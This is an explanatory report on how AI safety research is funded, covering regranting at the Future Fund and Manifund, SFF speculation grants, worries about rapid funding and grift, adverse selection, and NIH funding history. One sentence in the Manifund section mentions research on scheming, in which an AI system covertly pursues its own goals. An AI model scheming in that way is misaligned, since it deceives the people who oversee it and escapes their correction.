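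The open call ran for three weeks and brought in over 1,700 applications. First reviewers gave 43 percent at least 4 out of 10, but the fund financed only 4 percent. It decided on a large majority within about two weeks, but about 12 percent took longer because they were complex, late, expensive or in unfamiliar fields. Obvious rejections and some of the clearest acceptances were quick. Staff and advisers spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and the whole process took about twice as long as they had hoped. They judged that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent.

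The fund had hoped the call would attract founders from outside its usual circles, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but it got few of them. Most of the applications it liked came from people already working in its areas of interest or involved in effective altruism. One reader pointed out that three weeks is very little time for a newcomer with a full-time job to develop a fundable idea, so the result is weaker evidence about open calls in general than the fund's disappointment might suggest.

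### The collapse in November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. People who had quit jobs or hired staff because of those promises had to look for other funding, and some who had already been paid worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back.

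The six-month trial had ended only weeks earlier. The fund had planned to follow it with a systematic review of the process and the quality of the grants. In June it had still called the results for new projects and new people promising but too early to judge. The collapse also made the grants harder to evaluate, because a project that failed in 2023 might have been a poor choice or a good one that lost its funding.

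The Future Fund had partly randomized who took part in which version of the program, which might have allowed a better test than a review. One reader suggested using this to learn which kinds of grantmaker make better grants, the way economists use the random assignment of judges to court cases. Someone would have had to assess the projects a few years later, including those the fund had turned down. At the end of 2022, regranting had a favorable report from its organizers but no measured results. Critics also complained about the culture of easy money that year, and the regranting trial can't show whether they were right.

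### Manifund's smaller, public version

One of the Future Fund's larger regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction market company. Austin Chen, who had worked there, founded Manifund in 2023, and it has run AI safety regranting every year since. By July 2026, its 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects. The grants totaled $5.1 million, about a twentieth of what the Future Fund had set aside for regranting.

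In the funding cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million, out of a budget of $2.1 million. The smaller grants included $600 to help someone present a poster at a conference in Tokyo and $500 for emergency travel. Five regrantors gave a combined $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI. Eight projects received more than half of the money.

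The regrantors spent nearly all their money, which suggests that Manifund was shorter of donations than of people to direct them. But some of the money went to causes that regranting was not really meant to find. Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, although he noted that this was not the kind of grant he had planned to make. He had wanted to support individuals researching scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. He didn't say in the note whether he lacked time to look for such people or found too few of them, both of which are problems that full-time grantmakers also face.

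Manifund's fundraising post *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reviews the program's best grants. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organization that later merged with another, Resolution. Coefficient then gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been a stake in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the regranting program has cost so far.

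The calculation shows that regrantors found a promising team early, but it counts a later grant as impact. Coefficient's grant reflects what its grantmakers expected Resolution to do with the money. It is also hard to say how much of the later growth depended on the first $143,000, since another funder might have provided it. Manifund chose this example from several hundred grants for a post asking for donations.

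Some of the smaller successes make a more convincing case for local knowledge. In October 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for the modest support he needed. A funder that waited for proposals might never have heard from him. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of work, so he didn't have to look for a job. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. Another regrant, of $2,500, was the first funding for Neuronpedia, which began as a game and became a set of tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inner workings of AI models.

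Manifund claims less credit for its $335,000 to Apollo Research, because Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Regrantors supplied a significant share of Apollo's early funding, but they did not discover Apollo.

For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million and ideally $5 million. The larger sum would fund 15 proven regrantors at $200,000 each and 20 more at $50,000 each, with some left for top-ups. Manifund also planned to ask regrantors who work at AI companies to contribute some of their own money, now that their shares were becoming easier to sell. Its *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) lists the people it wanted, many, though not all, of whom had agreed. Finding willing regrantors seems to have been easier than finding donors, at least at this scale.

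### Speculation grants

SFF had been using a method similar to regranting for years. Its main grant rounds use the S-Process, in which part-time recommenders judge how valuable extra money would be to each applicant and software combines their judgments into suggested grants. Twelve people served as recommenders in 2026, two of them anonymously. The rounds happen on a fixed schedule, so an organization that needs money between rounds may have to wait months.

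To fill the gap, SFF gave volunteers budgets for faster "speculation grants," which each volunteer could approve without a committee. The program started with about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* later lists about 20 grantors with $10 million. By 2026, around 40 grantors had a combined budget of about $20 million.

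SFF adjusts the volunteers' budgets through what it calls impact futures. When the S-Process later evaluates a project that a volunteer funded, that volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on the result. This creates a track record without anyone having to write a performance review. But a volunteer can also gain a larger budget by predicting what the recommenders will like, whether or not the project turns out to help.

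An applicant now needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed a place in an SFF round, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The volunteers who make these grants get money out quickly, and they also save the recommenders time by sorting applications first.

SFF's 2026 round also shows that delays can return after outside evaluators finish their work. It recommended $63 million, far more than expected, but the head of the organization that runs it admitted that the process had caused confusion, late decisions and a backlash from some evaluators. According to Manifund, SFF's organizers declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended and asked a panel of outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. In October SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid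 him a speculation grant.

### Dollars moved per worker

Regranting is often presented as a way to give more money with fewer staff. Manifund has about two full-time staff and passed on about $6 million in 2025. Regrantors directed only about $2 million of this, while donors and other funders using the platform directed most of the rest. If 13 regrantors each worked the hoped-for minimum of five hours a month, together they put in 780 hours a year, or about 0.4 of a full-time job.

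Nobody has published how much of their working time Manifund's two staff members spend on the program, so the last column of the table gives a range, from all of it to none.

| 2025 | Coefficient | Manifund, all giving | Manifund regranting, including regrantors' time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money moved | $409 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Full-time workers | 75 | 2 | 0.4 to 2.4 |
| Money per worker | $5.5 million | $3 million | $0.8 million to $4.9 million |
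| Grants or projects per worker | 3 | 72 | 60 to 360 |

Regranting moved less money per person than Coefficient did, even if Manifund's staff spent no time on it. The true gap is probably wider, because the figure of 75 staff for Coefficient is an estimate from late 2026 that includes a share of its support staff, and its team was probably smaller in 2025. Regranting made far more grants per person, but the average regrant was about $14,000, less than a hundredth of Coefficient's average grant.

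Grant size explains most of this, and the selection method explains much less. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which moves quickly to fill urgent gaps, gave an estimated $15 million in 2025 with about one full-time employee and no regrantors. The Future Fund's comparison is fairer in one respect, because the same team ran both programs in the same months. It spent less than half as much staff time per dollar on regranting as on the open call, even including setup, but that count left out the regrantors' own hours.

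Regranting gives foundations access to people they can't hire. If Nanda or Hobbhahn would never take a full-time job at Coefficient, five hours of their attention each month add to the number of people judging grants, at no loss to Coefficient. Manifund makes a related argument, that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible, since most experts know of a few good projects that nobody has funded. The argument also implies that each regrantor's budget has to stay small. Manifund has used 22 regrantors in three years. A thousand regrantors with $100,000 each would move $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

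### One person's judgment, and that person's friends

Larger budgets would help, but a light check is easier to defend for a $10,000 research stipend than for a $5 million grant. Manifund sees an advantage in letting people decide alone, because committees tend to reject unusual projects. It also means that no one else can catch a mistake, although the loss on a small grant is limited. A funder that checks less may also receive the projects that better-informed funders have refused, a problem known as adverse selection. Nanda considered this risk when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people writing about AI, and concluded that existing funders had simply missed the fellowship.

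Regrantors sometimes rely on each other's judgment, so the number of backers can overstate how many people have checked a project. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Hubinger was the first to back Timaeus, and two others added money because of his grant and endorsement. This avoided repeating the same investigation three times, but it meant that the project got only one careful assessment. In March 2026, four regrantors gave $10,000 each to Transluce, an AI oversight group. If each of them had investigated it properly, they would have done four investigations for a total of $40,000 in funding.

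Regranting's reliance on personal networks is harder to separate from its benefits. Manifund tells regrantors that it would be more excited by a grant to someone they mentor than by one to the training program where they met. A mentor knows far more about a young researcher than a stranger could learn from references, but is also less likely to be impartial. Several of the 2025 regrantors had worked at organizations that earlier regrantors funded. That May, three regrantors each gave $5,000 to the team behind *AI 2027*, which included a fellow regrantor, Thomas Larsen. The grants were small and public, which is a reasonable safeguard against favoritism but does little for people with good ideas who don't know any regrantors.

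An open application helps such people if somebody reads it. Anyone can post a project on Manifund. The organizers have also considered building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to suggest who should apply. That would bring back some of the sorting work that regranting was supposed to avoid.

### A public record for new grantmakers

The newest schemes try to widen the group of people a funder can trust. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, had confirmed fifteen part-time evaluators by November. It also gives selected "direct grantors" a budget for immediate grants. If the next round allocates money to the same project, that money first repays the grantor's budget. This system is very similar to SFF's speculation grants, which Habryka had earlier helped design. Lightcone expected donors to grant about $45 million in the first round but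 had published no results by November 1. Donors normally pay evaluators a fee of 2 percent on top of their grants, though large donors pay less. If donors granted $45 million and all paid the full rate, the fifteen evaluators would share about $900,000 for a kind of work that others do as volunteers.

Reviewers on grantmaking.ai explain their choices in public, so a newcomer could build a reputation by writing good reviews and eventually receive a regranting budget. This would help funders, who otherwise have little evidence to use when hiring someone who has never made a grant. *Find funding fast* reports that the platform's first reviewers were Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, all of whom were already Manifund regrantors. The $1 million round therefore tested whether experienced people could review applications openly and quickly, but not whether the site could produce new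 grantmakers.

Letting reviewers see one another's scores and comments may also make the record of their judgment less reliable. If reviewers copy one another, a newcomer can appear to have excellent judgment by agreeing with Kidd. One reader warned that reviewers might anchor on early comments or well-known names, and suggested collecting their views before they saw anyone else's. The organizers considered hiding scores from other reviewers but decided against it for that round. The founders had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but as of November 1, 2026, they had not announced a second round.

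## The 2022 boom and the worry that fast money funds weak projects

In the spring of 2022, while the Future Fund was running its regranting trial, people in effective altruism began arguing in public about whether so much money, given so quickly, would reach worthwhile projects. If faster giving means funding much worse projects, even a funder with plenty of money and staff has good reason to go slowly.

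Rapid funding can lower quality in several ways, and a funder could suffer from one without the others.

| Problem | How it happens | What one would observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling bar | The funder has paid for its best options and moves down the list | New grants do worse than old ones, even with equally careful investigation |
| Less checking | Each grantmaker handles more money in the same hours | More failures that a reference call would have predicted |
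| Adverse selection | Projects that careful funders refused go to the quick one | Grantees with earlier rejections do worse than the rest |
| Applicants drawn by money | Grants attract people who care little about the work | Many applicants have no earlier interest in the topic and leave it when the grant ends |
| Pay rises that buy no extra work | Funders bid for the same few people | Cost per researcher rises while headcount and output stay flat |
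| Renewals of weak projects | Ending a grant costs jobs, and a rich funder can avoid the choice | Renewal rates barely depend on results |
| Good people moved to weak teams | New organizations recruit from strong ones | Established teams lose key staff and slow down, while the new teams achieve less |

A funder's bar can fall even if it judges every project correctly, since its 51st-best option may be slightly worse than its 50th. More grantmakers would help with checking projects and with adverse selection, but they wouldn't stop funders from bidding up pay. Hiring them could also weaken strong teams further if they came from those teams.

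A funder's acceptance rate is a poor measure of its standards. The Future Fund's open call rejected nearly all applicants, but many weak applications will lower the acceptance rate regardless of the funder's standards. The effect of staff moving to new projects is even harder to track, because a new project can look excellent on paper while its founders' departure damages the organization they left.

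### The warnings of spring 2022

In April 2022 a pseudonymous forum user, CitizenTen, published *The Vultures Are Circling*. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from late 2025, quotes at length a passage in which CitizenTen claimed that people online were telling each other they could win grants by pretending to care about a cause. Some had reportedly set up chat servers for gaming the admission process. As an example of the temptation, CitizenTen cited the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships with no strings attached.

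CitizenTen still favored risky grants, including grants to young people, and opposed both stricter funding and tests of commitment to the movement. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen said the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and that the behavior was not yet common. Michael Townsend, a researcher at the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can, also wanted to know where these conversations were happening, but he thought it would be surprising if news of so much money had not spread.

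In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) worried that generous grants gave even sincere people a reason to talk themselves into the views that funders favored. A reference check won't catch an applicant who has done this. Rosenfeld also worried that the grants made the movement more dependent on the judgment of a few grantmakers, and that outsiders could see the spending as wasteful and self-serving. Even so, Rosenfeld thought the spending was probably very good overall.

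Another highly rated post, in May, argued that the biggest risk was grift. The writer feared that people who didn't care about the goals would gain influence, hide bad news and drive out honest colleagues, until grift consumed nearly everything. The direct loss was less of a concern, since wasting even half the money is tolerable when the best projects are many times better than typical ones. The writer based this argument on large companies, where managers can control what their superiors learn. The evidence was secondhand remarks and one well-funded person's admission that the case for their work was weak by the donors' own standards, though the writer still expected that project to do a lot of good if it succeeded.

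Several readers doubted that grift would take over. One argued that a person might win a first grant with the right words but would need results to get more money. When someone asked for examples of AI safety organizations that had found it harder to get funding because of poor results, the person who replied named one and said that other cases were not public. This is thin evidence that weak projects were losing funding at renewal. Another reader thought a determined scammer could make more money elsewhere.

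Scarcity can also favor applicants who cheat. One commenter pointed out that if only the very best performers in an interview get a job, many of them will be people who found the questions beforehand. A program with a lower bar gives honest applicants less reason to cheat. The same commenter suggested combining easy admission with low pay to put off ambitious opportunists, though this would probably also put off capable people with good alternatives.

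Will MacAskill (2022), a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, called the money both an enormous responsibility and an incredible opportunity in *EA and the current funding situation*, and asked for "judicious ambition." By then people on both sides of the debate had described plausible incentives, but nobody had compared the grants made during the boom with earlier ones.

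The posts are testimony, mostly from people inside the movement, and aren't evidence of how common the problems were. The Atlas Fellowship later closed. Its organizers cited less impact from its programs than they had expected, the changed funding landscape, and some staff members' wish to work on AI safety, none of which implies that its scholars were insincere.

Money probably attracts people more easily when they give up less by changing course. Using data from the US National Institutes of Health, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) found that it took a substantial amount of funding for particular topics to move a scientist even to a slightly different one. However, the scientists who pursued these grants seemed to be more productive, which may have more than offset the cost of attracting them. A student with no established research program has much less to lose by switching, so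 the warnings of 2022 are more plausible for student stipends than for grants to senior researchers.

The warnings returned when people began to expect large donations from employees of the AI company Anthropic. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* argued that FTX's collapse had ended the debate before the movement worked out how abundant money affects a community built on trust. One reader replied that rich donors would probably hire their own staff and choose charities directly, so the movement didn't need a big conversation about money it might never control.

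Another commenter on that post worried more about donors who still held shares in AI companies than about a student faking interest to get a free trip. Organizations might avoid work that could upset those donors, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. The commenter suggested that organizations disclose what proportion of their money came from such donors and cap it. A third commenter proposed asking applicants to show useful work they had already done on the problem. That would make it harder to fake interest, but it would favor people who could afford to work unpaid.

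In 2026, *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* responded to a widely shared article that predicted $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropic money. Its writer feared that advertising the money would attract real scammers, but accepted that people who saw the work as just another job might do no harm. One reader expected the money to arrive gradually and wanted the movement to invest heavily in grantmaking so that scrutiny could keep up. The 2025 and 2026 posts both quoted CitizenTen's original passage, but neither added a documented case of someone winning a grant under false pretenses.

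### What other funders had already refused

Grantmakers have given more specific accounts of adverse selection. In 2023 a part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, described projects that the fund or another central grantmaker had turned down. Many of these later got money from other grantmakers or private donors. The grantmaker changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants.

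In one case, an academic described a promising new line of AI safety research that nobody at the fund knew much about. The grantmaker asked a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said such work was common there. Another application used many fashionable terms and had a few endorsements, but after careful reading the fund's staff could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Some applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had not explained why. The fund rejected a few applications over credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts.

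Some donors told another manager at the fund that they had backed projects because they were confident the fund would also back them, but more slowly. In several of these cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

The fund often had good reasons not to share its objections. Some of its information was confidential, and publishing criticism would take time, anger people and discourage others from applying. A public rejection might also influence other funders too much. Many funders didn't think to ask whether the fund had seen an application, and applicants had little reason to mention a rejection.

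This hurts a quick funder more when a careful funder has already seen more of its applicants. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are good. A careful funder sees all 100 and accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the weak ones. That leaves 8 good projects and 48 weak ones, so a quick funder choosing at random from the remainder would pick a good one only 14 percent of the time. If the careful funder had seen only a random half of the projects, 31 percent of the remainder would be good. A regrantor avoids this problem by finding a researcher before any other funder does.

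The Long-Term Future Fund's cases show that adverse selection happens, but not how often, because the grantmaker chose them partly for being interesting or involving possible harm. The grantmaker said that most rejections simply reflected a view that the likely results didn't justify the cost. One case also supports moving faster. While the grantmaker was looking into minor concerns about an applicant, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. The grantmaker later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

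A better test would follow rejected projects that found money elsewhere and compare them with projects that no other funder had refused. Meanwhile, a quick funder can ask applicants where else they have applied and call those funders, which takes far less time than a second investigation. A member of Manifund's team replied that the examples made them somewhat more inclined to check with other funders, but doubted that the problem deserved significant resources.

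### A doubled budget that stopped growing

Medical research is a better-documented case of rapid funding growth. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the NIH's annual budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined what happened during the increase and after it stopped. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, the budget grew by 66 percent over those five years. It then grew by 3 percent in 2004, before adjusting for inflation, and not at all in 2007.

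The figures below cover the NIH's standard research grants. Except in the last row, they concern new projects, including those of experienced scientists.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Average award | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at first submission | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
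| Success rate for continuing a project | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |

During the boom, the NIH increased the average award by 59 percent and the number of awards by 30 percent. Scientists responded with more proposals, so the success rate barely changed. These figures show no sign that the agency was desperate to spend money, but a steady success rate doesn't show whether the extra proposals were as good as the earlier ones.

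When growth stopped, scientists submitted even more proposals, because each was less likely to be funded and a laboratory without a grant might have to close. By 2007, successful applicants needed about two submissions per award. Scientists therefore spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review their colleagues' proposals. A funding cut can overload a funder's reviewers, as a boom can.

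Young scientists suffered much of the harm. Laboratories had hired many more postdocs, who do much of the hands-on research on temporary contracts, while the number of scientists leading laboratories hardly changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s to find positions in academic research. The imbalance began before the doubling, but the extra money didn't fix it. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, many of the new postdocs had trained abroad because American universities could not produce more PhDs quickly enough.

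By 2013 the NIH's budget was worth 21.7 percent less than in 2003 after inflation, according to *Physician-scientists in the United States at 2020*. *The writing on the wall* partly blames the squeeze on research institutions, which had hired more scientists, built more laboratories and made salaries more dependent on NIH money as if growth would continue.

Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the extra money had raised scientific output, since American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate. They cautioned that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that a count of papers does not measure their quality. In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) also calls the effects mixed and recommends that any future increase come with experiments and evaluation.

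*Does more money lead to more innovation?*, a working paper by Lerchenmueller (2018), reports a worse result. It compares scientists who won their first major NIH grant before the doubling with others who won theirs near its end, matching each group with similar scientists who had no such grant. The later winners published 14 percent fewer papers over the next five years, and their work received 16 percent fewer citations and was 9 percent less novel.

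Lerchenmueller attributes the drop mainly to top scientists choosing safer projects when money was easier to get, and finds little sign that the NIH picked worse proposals. If so, a boom can lower quality even when the same capable people get the grants. But for grants awarded near the end of the doubling, most of the next five years fell within the squeeze, so some scientists may have chosen safer projects because they feared losing their next grant.

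Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising spending gradually, because opening five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. They also suggest reserve funds to support researchers when growth slows, and more program officers to handle proposals.

As in this case, AI safety depends on one large funder, and its programs train people for jobs that other grants must support. The Future Fund's collapse was far more abrupt than the squeeze at the NIH. But AI safety fellowships can train people in months, and those who don't find nonprofit jobs may find work at AI companies. The argument for gradual growth also assumes that a funder has time. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years may reasonably accept more disruption, though it can still limit the damage by telling grantees how long the money will last and keeping a reserve for renewals.

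### Higher pay for the same work

A larger research budget doesn't buy proportionally more research if there aren't enough researchers to hire. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) noted that most research spending goes to salaries and that the supply of scientists responds slowly to pay. Using wage data, Goolsbee found that government spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defense. Conventional estimates of the spending's effectiveness might therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high.

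If an estimate is 50 percent too high, the true effect is two-thirds of the estimate, so a third of the supposed benefit disappears. If it is 30 percent too high, a little under a quarter disappears. An overestimate of 30 to 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that 30 to 50 percent of the money went into higher wages.

Employers that got no government money also had to pay more. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers competing for electrical engineers whose wages government research had pushed up. An AI safety funder could have the same effect. If its grants let one institute outbid another for a researcher, the first will report a successful hire, but the field will have gained a researcher only if the second can find someone equally good.

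Goolsbee's figures don't apply directly to AI safety, where salaries also have to compete with those of AI companies. A raise that keeps a good researcher in the field is useful even though it doesn't increase the number of staff. Over time, higher pay can also attract people from other areas of machine learning. Romer argues in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that funding the demand for scientists works only if the education system can supply more of them. This supports funding AI safety training programs before, or at least alongside, larger research budgets.

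Research spending can still be a good investment even if some of it is wasted on wages. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) studied changes in American research budgets since the Second World War and estimated returns of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense research. Those returns came from long-run increases in business productivity, so they are a limited guide for a funder trying to reduce a risk within a few years.

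### A lower average and a higher total

Quality can fall even when pay stays the same and every grant gets a careful review. In 2009 an economic stimulus law gave the NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The agency spent $1.7 billion of it on about 4,500 projects that reviewers had considered worth funding but had missed the cutoff. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared these projects with those that had won regular funding.

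The papers from the extra projects had 13.8 percent less impact per dollar, measured by citations. The projects were no more likely to produce nothing, but their papers were less likely to be among the most cited. A funder that only counted failures would therefore have missed the loss of impact from lowering its standards. This loss could matter a great deal in AI safety if a few exceptional projects account for most of the value.

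Other evidence from the NIH suggests that lowering the bar slightly reduces the quality of funded work even less. Lab Manager reports a study in which the agency's top-ranked grants did barely better than those ranked around the 20th percentile, although reviewers could tell very good proposals from those in the bottom half. Gowder describes another study, of NIH grants to small businesses, in which 19 companies that received stimulus money did about as well as 479 with regular funding, though 19 is a small sample. The $1.7 billion in Park and colleagues' comparison was also only about 3 percent of the NIH's regular budget over two years, and the agency already had a long list of reviewed proposals. A funder that doubles its giving in a young field may have to go much further down its list.

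Suppose a funder gives $100 million a year, and each $1 million does one unit of good on average. It then doubles its giving, and the extra grants do half as much good per dollar. The total good rises from 100 units to 150, while the average per $1 million falls from 1 unit to 0.75. Someone who compared a random grant from before the increase with one from after it would probably conclude that the funder had become worse at its job, even though it did 50 percent more good that year.

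The increase was worth making only if the extra $100 million did more good than it would have if saved or given to another cause. If the alternative would produce 0.3 units per $1 million, the funder gives up 30 units to gain 50. If it would produce 0.6, the funder gives up 60 and should not have increased its spending. Shorter timelines usually lower the value of saving the money, so a grant can do less good and still be worth making.

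Even when doubling funding is worthwhile overall, the last grants may not be. Suppose an extra $100 million is granted, and the value of each additional $1 million falls steadily from 0.9 units to 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If the money could produce 0.3 units per $1 million elsewhere, the funder should stop after the first $75 million, because the final $25 million would produce 5 units as grants and 7.5 elsewhere. A funder can't work out where to stop from the average value of past grants, which is what evaluations usually measure.

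Growth can also make the original grants worse. Suppose the same grantmakers handle twice the money and check each grant less. If the first $100 million then does 10 percent less good, the gain from the added money shrinks from 50 units to 40. If the first $100 million does half as much good, the gain disappears. Losses from higher pay or from staff leaving strong teams would also reduce the total, even though the new grants might look good on their own.

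A project can do more harm than wasting its grant, which is the worst outcome the example has assumed so far. It could make policymakers hostile to AI safety, spread dangerous information or speed up the technology it was meant to make safer. The Manifund team member who discussed adverse selection compared grantmaking to investing in early-stage startups, where one huge success can pay for 99 failures. Another commenter objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a combative spokesperson can do damage far beyond the cost of a grant.

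The Manifund team member accepted the point and gave two examples. In the first, one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, for a net gain of 600. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each but three do 1,000 units of harm each, for a net loss of 1,000, so a funder would do better to fund none of them.

Careful screening is valuable in the second case. If it stops two of the three harmful projects, the loss of 1,000 becomes a gain of 1,000, and the funder still breaks even if it also rejects one of the two great successes by mistake. In the first case, a screen that stops all four harmful projects is worthwhile only if it has less than a 40 percent chance of rejecting the great success, even before counting staff costs. The Manifund team member thought the real world was closer to the first case, and that the best projects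 often look unpromising at the start. They cited Manifold Markets, which several funders had turned down before one took a chance on it. Their own project had benefited from a lenient funder, which may have influenced this view. Nobody has measured which case AI safety is closer to.

Having many funders makes harmful projects harder to stop, because a project needs only one of them to approve it. If each of five funders independently has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a harmful project, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will fund it. An excellent but unusual project that each funder is just as likely to reject has the same chance of being funded. Funders can keep much of the benefit of having many funders by warning one another about specific harms while judging for themselves whether a project is promising.

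## 2023 to 2025: a fall in funds, then more staff and more grants

After FTX collapsed, many people who had counted on its Future Fund turned to the remaining funders, which faced different limits. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older, separate fund that makes small grants to individuals and new projects, was short of staff time and, by mid-2023, also short of money. Open Philanthropy had far more money, even after a bad year for its main donor, but only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants.

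### The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) describes a fund run mostly by people with other jobs. Asya Bergal, who had chaired it since February 2021, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. Its parent organization, EA Funds, had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

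As chair, Bergal replaced three fixed application rounds a year with a form that was always open. She thinks this brought in good projects that other funders missed, but it also made busy managers track a separate deadline for each applicant.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |
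| Share of applications funded | 16% | 30% |
| Average grant | $38,000 | $35,000 |

The fund's acceptance rate nearly doubled, although the later period includes about eight months of the 2022 boom, when money was easier to get.

The fund did not publish its hours per application, so these figures are rough estimates. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), one of the fund's managers put its labor at around 1.5 full-time workers. At 2,000 hours a year each, they had about 3.4 hours per application, or 11 hours per grant, including administration. Five managers working three to ten hours a week would have had between one and three hours per application. Serious candidates presumably got more than the average and obvious rejections much less.

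From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. A few very long waits raised the mean over the fund's whole history to 54 days, close to the eight-week limit stated on its website. Someone with long experience in nonprofit fundraising guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months on average. The fund was quick by that standard, but a researcher choosing between a small grant and a job offer may not be able to wait two months.

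Bergal herself had become a bottleneck. By default, one manager evaluated each application and she checked the result. She found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its evaluator had been at the fund. If that held exactly, an application would take her four times as long if its evaluator had been there three months rather than a year. Turnover was high, so she was often checking the work of newcomers.

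Hiring people Bergal considered weaker made this worse. They sometimes rejected a grant she thought was really good, or missed a reason a grant was bad. She couldn't tell from a summary when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the whole application. The fund could have raised its output by checking less, but she was confident that lowering the standard for managers would lead to worse grants. She was less sure whether the extra speed would be worth it.

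Others with grantmaking experience disagreed. A former manager of the fund wanted it to hire people with more time and less expertise. The former manager wrote that busy managers relied on personal networks and Open Philanthropy's opinions, so known applicants had a better chance and ambitious new organizations were hard to assess. If so, the staff shortage affected who received money as well as how quickly they got it, which can't be seen in the yearly total.

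Someone from SoGive, which had run its own grants program, said that junior staff had done much of the work and that senior people rarely revived an application the juniors wanted to reject. Parikh's team doubted that this would work on a larger scale. It estimated that SoGive had handled about 26 applications, compared with roughly 1,000 a year at the Long-Term Future Fund.

### The fund's appeals for money

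Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022. *EA Funds organisational update* (Parikh, 2023) announced in August 2023 that Open Philanthropy would no longer give a fixed grant. For six months it would instead add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Open Philanthropy and EA Funds wanted more distance from each other after FTX's collapse, partly so that small projects would depend less on a single funder's opinion. Bergal was to step down as chair for the same reason.

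The change came at a bad time, because private donations had been falling for a year. The fund thought it could spend $1 million a month on projects above its bar. It expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving the fund $640,000 a month short.

The Long-Term Future Fund asked the public for $2.7 million over six months. This was the difference between its planned budget of $6.2 million, including $200,000 for running costs, and the most that Open Philanthropy would add.

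The Long-Term Future Fund was asking for donations when its managers described the projects it couldn't afford, so they had reason to speak well of them. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined as a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications, far more than the budget allowed. Many applicants had just finished the MATS program and hoped to continue their research. Open Philanthropy's early grant to MATS, then a student project, had helped produce more promising researchers than the fund could pay for.

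More money alone would not have solved the fund's problems. One manager told prospective donors that the fund wasn't well set up to use a large sum because it had limited staff and was slow to reply, and recommended a modest amount of funding. This is fairly credible evidence of a staff shortage, since the manager was weakening an appeal for money.

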